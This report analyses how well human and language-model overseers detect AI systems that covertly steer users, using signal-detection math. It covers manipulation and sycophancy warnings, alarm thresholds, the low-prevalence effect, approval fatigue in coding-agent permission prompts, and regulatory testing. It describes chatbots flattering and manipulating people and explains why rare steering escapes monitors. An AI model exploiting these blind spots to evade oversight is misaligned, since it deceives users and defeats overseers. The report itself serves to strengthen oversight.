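The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. In the other two, the dog barked at suspicious messages, named the suspected tactic and asked the person to reflect. One of these groups also had to type a reply to the dog before continuing.

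| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing task | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alert | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alert and required reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Overall, 80% of people flagged none of the manipulative messages, and flagging did not differ significantly between groups. Yet the simple alert reduced compliance by 18 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 28, by this report's calculation). No other intervention made a significant difference, though with 30 people per group the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The required reply did not significantly change the alert's effect.

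Poonsiriwong and colleagues infer that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. Claims to human memories or feelings drew the most flags (14%), but people still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. The team also cites five misinformation experiments in which inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but helped them judge what was true only when combined with a reminder about accuracy.

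The flags are poor evidence of what people noticed. Participants could flag any message, but the published flagging rate counts only the messages scripted to be manipulative, so neither d′ nor the criterion can be calculated from it. Some people may also have noticed manipulation but not flagged it because they didn't want to interrupt the task.

The flags are even less informative in the alerted groups, because the dog had just told people which message it suspected and why, and someone who had dismissed an alert had little reason to report the same message again. When asked afterwards how present manipulation had been, people who saw the simple alert gave an average rating of 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.5 among those who had no help. They may not have believed the dog, or the question may not have captured what they knew, so the lower rating doesn't show that the alert worked without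 their awareness.

The software did the detecting in this experiment. In the group with the simple alert, it correctly identified about 87% of the manipulative messages and wrongly identified about 23% of the others as manipulative, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.9 (calculated for this report from the average numbers of errors). The alert gave some of that sensitivity to people who might have had little of their own.

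It isn't clear how selectively people used the help, because the published compliance rates cover only the steered suggestions. In those rates, a person who became warier of all the chatbot's advice would look the same as one who rejected only the manipulative advice. The hotel choices at least show that some decisions improved. Half the people without help chose the hotel that the chatbot favoured, although it cost more and had lower ratings, compared with only 13% of those who saw the simple alert.

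### Why some warnings fail

Other warnings have been much less effective. The warnings in the autocomplete study did not reduce the shift in writers' attitudes, and the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop did little to make the assistant's sales pitch less persuasive.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For others, the banner added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. Both banners slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to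 repair the relationship. A third banner, which said only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect on anything measured.

Writers also ignored warnings about how AI changes the impression they make. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assistance made writers seem more extreme and more confident to readers, though most writers did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up, 669 people edited an AI-written paragraph until it expressed their opinion. Some first had to acknowledge notices such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Those who saw the notices edited no more often than other writers and were just as likely to prefer the AI version to their own. Writers in the follow-up were closer to overseers than most participants in this research because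 they had to check and approve the text.

By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning made chatbots less politically persuasive. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, chatbots usually argued against each person's existing view. Some participants first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Their attitudes moved 48% less than those of people who read no warning. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue added no significant benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

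A warning of political bias had a smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which was told to persuade them of the economists' consensus without deceiving them. ChatGPT changed their beliefs 23% less if they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party, and 28% less if the warning also linked the head of OpenAI to that party.

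| Study | What the AI system did | What resisting it required | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the person's side in a conflict | Accepting that they might be wrong | No reliable change in its influence |
| Röttger and colleagues | Wrote an opinion in the person's name | Rewriting or rejecting a polished text | No reliable change in edits or preferences |
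| Orchinik and Rand | Usually argued against the person's political view | Keeping their existing view | Attitudes moved 48% less |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued against an economic misconception | Keeping their existing view | Beliefs moved 23% to 28% less |

The most plausible explanation for the difference is that flattery is harder to resist than an argument. When a chatbot argues against someone's opinion, a warning gives them a reason to keep it, but they can resist flattery only by giving up a comfortable belief about themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may think a general warning applies only to others, and that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the labels did not reduce.

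The content of the warning may matter too. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a balanced notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to correct them. The partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than this notice did. Orchinik and Rand's message was also general, but it raised the possibility that someone had instructed the chatbot to manipulate. People may respond more strongly to a warning that a chatbot could be working against them than to one that it could be flawed. No experiment here varied the wording and the chatbot's stance together, so their effects are hard to separate.

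Some of the conflict may come from how the studies measured success. The message tested by Orchinik and Rand reduced attitude change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Assuming attitudes had a standard deviation of 20 to 30 points, this report calculates the effect as 0.07 to 0.10 standard deviations. The banners about sycophancy reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which was not significant. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes before and after the conversation, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured beliefs only afterwards. Measuring at both times removes much of the variation between people, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

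Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. Their intervals for the two sycophancy banners extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so they can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. This argument doesn't extend to the banners' effect on willingness to repair the relationship, where the estimates were close to zero and in opposite directions. The study also had no group that talked to an ordinary chatbot, so the share of the chatbot's influence that the banners removed is unknown.

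The 48% figure is also uncertain. Without a warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.4 points across both experiments (interval 0.5 to 16.3). Two points is about a quarter of that average, not half. Neither fraction is precise, because the averages weight the experiments and topics differently, but there is strong evidence that the warning had some effect.

### Resistance is not detection

A warning that makes people resist everything protects them from manipulation but also makes them resist good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison show this directly, because their chatbot was correcting mistakes. Among people who strongly believed a misconception, 34% of those who got no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who got the stronger warning. Transcripts suggest that the warned people were still paying attention, since they wrote more and argued back more.

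Studies of warnings also need conversations without steering, to check whether people reject sound advice, which is the equivalent of a false alarm in detection. Researchers could assign people to a steering or an honest chatbot, with or without a warning. A warning that improves judgement should weaken the steering chatbot's influence and leave the honest one's largely intact. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that preserving the benefit of accurate AI is a problem for future work. General trust in AI held up after their warning, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that people would still take good advice from it.

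Even selective resistance isn't enough for overseers. An engineer who reads a slanted summary and approves nothing risky has avoided being steered, but if they raise no concern, their caution won't protect the coding agent's next reviewer. Orchinik and Rand report no measure of whether people detected the persuasion, so their result can't show whether warned people would have told anyone about it.

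### When to test again

A finding that influence is covert depends on the observers' training and the date of the test. In the Czech experiment, one group scored barely above chance, while another, which had done fewer than 20 comparisons with feedback, scored clearly above it. A company that had tested only the first group might have called the texts nearly undetectable, and an afternoon of training could have made that false. A new model can make detection harder again. The expert who recognised most AI articles missed nearly all of those by o1-pro.

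Performance can also fall when neither the model nor the observer changes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose their monitor from nine candidates because it agreed with the script most often, on 92% of test messages, but during the experiment it agreed about 80% of the time. Regression to the mean makes some decline likely, so a monitor chosen this way needs a second test on new conversations before anyone relies on it.

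An organisation should record which model version it tested, when it ran the test, and what its overseers had learned by then. It should test again when the developer changes the model or its instructions, when new overseers take over, and after any training. Repeating the test some months after training also makes sense, because skills people show during practice may fade.

The retest needs new steered and clean episodes from the current model. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one in the Czech experiment, a study would need about 380 forced-choice pairs judged by trained overseers and as many judged by untrained ones. To detect an improvement in d′ of 0.2, it would need about 1,230 per group (this report's calculations, which assume that overseers within a group have similar ability). The untrained group is essential if the model has changed since the last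 test, because otherwise a higher d′ could mean either that the course worked or that the new model's steering is easier to detect.

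## How readily should an overseer raise an alarm?

An overseer who can tell steered episodes from clean ones still has to decide how much suspicion justifies an alarm. The best cut-off depends on how common steering is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. When steering is rare, even a capable overseer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will hardly ever raise an alarm. An overseer can therefore fail to flag influence that they are able to detect.

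### The best cut-off

Let p be the base rate, the share of episodes that are steered. Before the overseer reads an episode, the odds that it is steered are p/(1 − p). If the overseer's level of suspicion after reading it is L times as likely for a steered episode as for a clean one, the odds become L × p/(1 − p).

Staying silent is a mistake if the episode is steered, and flagging it is a mistake if it is clean. The overseer should therefore flag it when the odds of steering, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging this gives the value that L has to exceed:

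β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

This is the best value for β, the threshold likelihood ratio. Since ln β = c × d′ when the two curves are equally wide, the best criterion is

c* = ln β* / d′

An overseer with a d′ of 2 would pick the steered episode out of a pair, one steered and one clean, 92% of the time. If 1 episode in 1,000 is steered and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β* is 999 and c* is about 3.5. Out of a million episodes, 1,000 of them steered, the overseer would then flag about 7 steered ones and 4 clean ones. This cut-off minimizes mistakes, but the overseer would still make about 997, only three fewer than someone who never flags anything.

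If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β* falls to about 1 and c* to about 0. The same overseer then catches 84% of steered episodes and flags 16% of clean ones. Because clean episodes are far more common, only about one alarm in 190 comes from a steered episode.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | c* | Steered episodes flagged | Clean episodes flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
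| 1 | 3.5 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 5 in 8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 44% | 1.6% | 1 in 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 84% | 16% | 1 in 190 |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 98% | 56% | 1 in 570 |

The overseer is equally able to detect the steering in every row. A forced-choice test would show that it is far from covert, but counting alarms in the first row would suggest that it is almost perfectly covert.

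The formula gives extreme answers when d′ is small, because it divides by d′. At the same base rate, an overseer with a d′ of 0.2 should flag almost nothing if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and almost everything if it is 10,000 times as bad. This overseer should flag between 1% and 99% of clean episodes only if a miss is between about 640 and 1,600 times as bad. Outside that range, reading the episodes hardly affects what the overseer should do, so adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem of nearly undetectable influence.

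### When a second check pays

An alarm that stops somebody's work is more disruptive than one that only prompts a closer look. Organisations can therefore use a looser threshold when a more careful check follows.

Suppose that missing a steered episode costs 100 times as much as stopping a clean one. A monitor with a d′ of 2, working alone, does best at a cut-off that catches 44% of steered episodes and stops 1.6% of clean ones. Now suppose it passes every episode above the neutral cut-off to a reviewer with a d′ of 3 who has separate evidence, for example from running the code instead of reading a summary of it. Out of a million episodes, the reviewer receives about 159,000, of which 1 in 190 is steered. At the reviewer's best cut-off, the two checks together catch 76% of steered episodes and stop 0.7% of clean ones, which is better than the monitor alone on both measures. Adding the reviewer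 saves money as long as each review costs less than about a quarter as much as a wrongful stop.

The reviewer can't recover the 16% of steered episodes that the monitor never passes on. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make independent errors. A copy of the same model rereading the same transcript would tend to repeat the monitor's mistakes, for the same reason that the gains from pooling are limited.

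Anthropic's search for break-ins also had two stages, but the base rate was much lower. The scan for signs of internet access passed 1.9% of the 481 million transcripts on to Claude. If the four incidents Anthropic found were the only ones, the base rate was about 1 in 120 million before the scan and 1 in 2.3 million after it (this report's calculation). If Claude had then wrongly flagged one in 10,000 clean transcripts, someone would have had to pick out the four real incidents from among 920 false alarms.

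### The base rate is a guess

Organisations rarely know how common steering is, and their own records can lead them to underestimate it. The overseer who catches 0.7% of steered episodes confirms about 7 cases in a million. If an organisation takes those 7 as the true number, it will set β* at about 140,000 instead of 999. At that threshold, the overseer would catch fewer than one steered episode in a million, and steering would seem to have disappeared.

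A company can estimate how many steered episodes its overseers miss by planting some and counting how many they catch. If they catch 0.7% of the planted episodes and confirm 7 real ones, the real total is probably closer to 1,000, provided that the planted episodes are about as hard to spot as real ones. The company could instead closely examine a random sample of unflagged episodes, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one steered episode.

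Costs are uncertain too. The formula assigns the same cost to every false alarm, but an overseer who has dismissed 189 of them may not look properly at the next alarm. Overseers should calculate the threshold for a range of base rates and costs. With a d′ of 2, a tenfold error in either moves c* by about 1.2, which is enough to cut the share of steering caught from 84% to 44%.

### How people search for rare things

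People also become more reluctant to report a target as it becomes rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, observers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The observers were laboratory volunteers, not people overseeing an AI system or targeted by one.

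This was not necessarily an error. If the volunteers had no response bias when targets were common, their d′ was about 3. At a prevalence of 1%, someone with that d′ would make the fewest errors by missing 53% of targets. The volunteers missed 30%, as if they considered one miss as bad as six false alarms (this report's calculations, which assume that their d′ stayed the same). Their reluctance to report targets would be a serious fault in airport security, cancer screening and much AI oversight, where a miss is far worse than six false alarms.

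The assumption that d′ stayed the same has good support. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to 0.37). The shift in criterion did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

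The true shift may be smaller, since the largest shifts came from small studies, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the others lacked the necessary data. In most of the studies, targets were present in 2% to 5% of displays, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when targets appear in 1 in 1,000.

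The best evidence about rarer targets comes from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

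In the game, players' misses depended on how often each kind of item appeared, not just on how often there was anything to find. An overseer who often sees a chatbot flatter people may therefore still miss the rare case in which it hides an option. Players may have missed rare items because they applied a stricter criterion to them, or because they had little chance to learn what those items looked like. Hit rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

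Feedback also influences the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards strictness when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broadened their idea of the target as it became rarer. Overseers could easily do the same with steering, which has vaguer boundaries than a gun in a suitcase. An overseer who hears about each false alarm may become too reluctant to flag, while one who gets no feedback may start to count ordinary enthusiasm as manipulation.

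### Making overseers readier to report

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one attempt, which interrupted the search with bursts of frequent targets and gave feedback during the bursts, raised the detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly loosened people's criterion for reporting a target.

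Planting test cases in the work can also help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people missed fewer rare targets when some trials contained a known target and were followed by feedback. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared in those trials. A company that plants only examples of flattery should therefore not expect its overseers to get much better at noticing omitted options. Planted cases aren't always worth the effort, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

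*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though prevalence had a larger effect than reward. An employer who wants overseers to act as if one miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms should not reward them for how many episodes they clear.

### Attention over a long session

Overseers may also catch less as a session goes on. Psychologists call sustained watching for rare events vigilance, and have mostly studied it with brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different, because an X-ray stays in view until the expert moves on. An AI agent's permission request also stays on the screen, but people can still stop reading such requests carefully.

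Anthropic had 1,053 people act as overseers and review commands from its coding agent, Claude Code, some of which were dangerous ones it had planted. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the reviewers caught 13.6% of the planted commands overall, about 17% early on and 5% after 50 or more requests.

Without a false-alarm rate, the decline has several possible explanations. If testers kept rejecting harmless commands at the same rate, d′ fell by about 0.7. If they rejected fewer of those too, their criterion may have become stricter by about 0.7 with no loss of sensitivity. The overall catch rate of 13.6% is also ambiguous, since it implies a d′ of 1.2 if testers rejected 1% of harmless commands but 0.2 if they rejected 10% (this report's calculations). Some testers probably never read the commands they missed, and neither d′ nor the criterion would explain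 those misses.

### What approval rates can and can't show

Companies can easily count how often people approve an AI agent's requests, and a high approval rate looks alarming. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, they approved 97%. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

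That explanation is plausible, but an approval rate can't establish it. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than Anthropic's users did. Three very different overseers could each approve 97%:

| Overseer | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |
| Distracted | 44% | 3.0% | 97% |
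| Asleep | 0% | 3.0% | 97% |

When harmful requests are rare, the rejection rate is nearly equal to the false-alarm rate and reveals almost nothing about the hit rate. Sensitivity and response bias each depend on both rates. Users also reject harmless commands that they don't want, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user was suspicious.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they don't approve everything out of habit. But people can judge a plan by whether it is what they want, while judging a command may require knowing what a script does, so this figure doesn't show whether users could recognise a dangerous command.

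People can make the same mistake with automatic monitors. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides which actions may go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a block by this classifier, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. To support that claim, somebody would have to check how many blocked actions were harmful and how many harmful actions got through.

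In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players acted as overseers, approving or denying a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% of all players did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The other 14% caught every threat partly because they blocked so many commands. Another 7% of players approved every command.

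Wauters warns that threats are much rarer in daily work and that players knew they were being tested. By the formula, with equal costs, a player with a d′ of 2 should catch about 75% of threats at the game's base rate but under 1% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Players' miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end. The rise could be due to fatigue, but Wauters suggests that players may instead have rushed as time ran out.

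### Language models that flag too much

The five language models that Chen and colleagues tested as overseers had the opposite problem. They caught nearly every error but also rejected many correct recommendations. The models differed considerably across the study's 4,551 usable judgements, and one came to reject almost everything as the accounts of the assistant's checking grew more elaborate.

| Overseer | Correct recommendations rejected, no account | Correct recommendations rejected, most elaborate account |
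|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |

The shortest account listed four steps, and longer ones went through the customer's requirements one by one. The most elaborate also included a claim that a particular requirement had been rechecked, and this claim was false when the recommendation was flawed. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected slightly more correct recommendations with the second-longest account (98%) than with the longest, so length alone doesn't explain the false alarms. For the two Claude models, the rise in false alarms was small enough that it could be due to chance.

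Part of the problem was missing information. In the conditions shown in the table, the customer reviews were not labelled with the restaurants they described. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's explanation was that it couldn't match a review to a restaurant. When Chen and colleagues added labels, that explanation disappeared, and Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. The overseers still caught nearly all the errors while rejecting fewer correct recommendations. This looks like a gain in sensitivity, although Chen and colleagues treat the labels as correcting the criterion. Even with labels, the three models most affected raised more false alarms as the accounts became more elaborate.

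Chen and colleagues also quantified the tradeoff between misses and false alarms. Averaged across the five models without labels, adding a detailed account cut misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half of the recommendations are flawed, this is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 is flawed, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful. At that rate, only about 1 in 960 alarms from Qwen3-Next-80B with the most elaborate account would be correct, which is hardly better than picking recommendations at random (this report's calculations).

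If a monitor raises too many false alarms, an organisation can require higher confidence before acting on an alarm, but this helps only if the monitor tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Gemma 3 27B was about 16 points less confident, on a 100-point scale, when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen3-Next-80B the difference was half a point, so no confidence threshold would remove its false alarms without removing most of its real ones.

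These results come from 19 tasks, all about restaurants, and from models since superseded by newer ones. The overseers could always see the review that exposed the error, and each flawed recommendation broke just one clear requirement. The experiment shows that an elaborate account did not make these overseers disregard evidence they could see. It can't show whether such an account would hide steering when the evidence is subtle or absent, which is the harder problem for an overseer.

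### What regulators could test

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how well an overseer must detect problems. Langer and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Or researchers could measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and step in while monitoring the system for a set period.

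A checklist takes little effort, but it can't distinguish between overseers with different thresholds. The overseer who catches 0.7% of steering and the one who catches 98% could have the same training certificate and the same stop button. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that experts at a 2025 seminar proposed measuring whether overseers detect erroneous outputs and override them. The experts also argued that overseers need real power over the system and access to the relevant information. A test should therefore record whether an alarm led to any action.

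Planting cases of steering lets an inspector measure an overseer's hit rate, but it can also change that rate. An overseer with a d′ of 2 who treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm would catch 44% of steering at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. If an inspector adds 100 steered episodes to 10,000 ordinary ones, steering becomes about 11 times as common. If the overseer adjusted fully to the new rate, the inspector would report a hit rate of 85%, which would hold only during inspections. Planting cases all year round would avoid this problem. It would probably also keep overseers readier to flag steering, with more false alarms as a result.

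The planted cases also need to resemble real steering, or a high score may not carry over, as with Wen and colleagues' probe. With 100 planted cases, a catch rate of 44% is accurate only to within about 10 percentage points.

False alarms are easier to measure because, when steering is rare, nearly all ordinary episodes contain none. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of ordinary episodes that overseers flag can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. A regulator could estimate the false-alarm rate from existing logs, as long as they record alarms separately from rejections for other reasons. If the regulator didn't check this rate, an organisation could pass a planted-case test by telling its overseers to flag everything, and training that only made overseers more suspicious would look like a success.

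Regulators could also ask companies to state their threshold and the reasons for it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies can justify in hindsight whatever they did. That would be harder if a company had to write down, before the test, the base rate it assumed and how serious it considered each kind of error. Article 14 of the Act offers some support for this demand, since it requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

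The regulator can then use the formula to calculate the costs implied by the overseers' behaviour and compare them with the stated costs. Suppose overseers flag 60% of planted cases and 2% of ordinary episodes. Their d′ is 2.3 and their c is 0.9, so β is about 8. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they are acting as if a miss cost 125 times as much as a false alarm. If the company has said that a miss would cost 10,000 times as much, its overseers require too much evidence before flagging an episode. But the threshold that matches the stated costs would flag 44% of ordinary episodes, so the company may have to add a second check or give its overseers better evidence.

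This kind of testing is expensive. Langer and colleagues point out that it requires expertise in running experiments with people, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it after an update or a change of staff. Small companies would feel the burden most. As one option, Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding empirical tests where its results are unclear. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result even for an overseer who never raises an alarm. A small test with planted cases would be a better way to decide whether a larger study is needed. An overseer who catches 5% of steering has a 36% chance of missing all 20 planted cases, whereas one who catches 84% would almost certainly find more than half.
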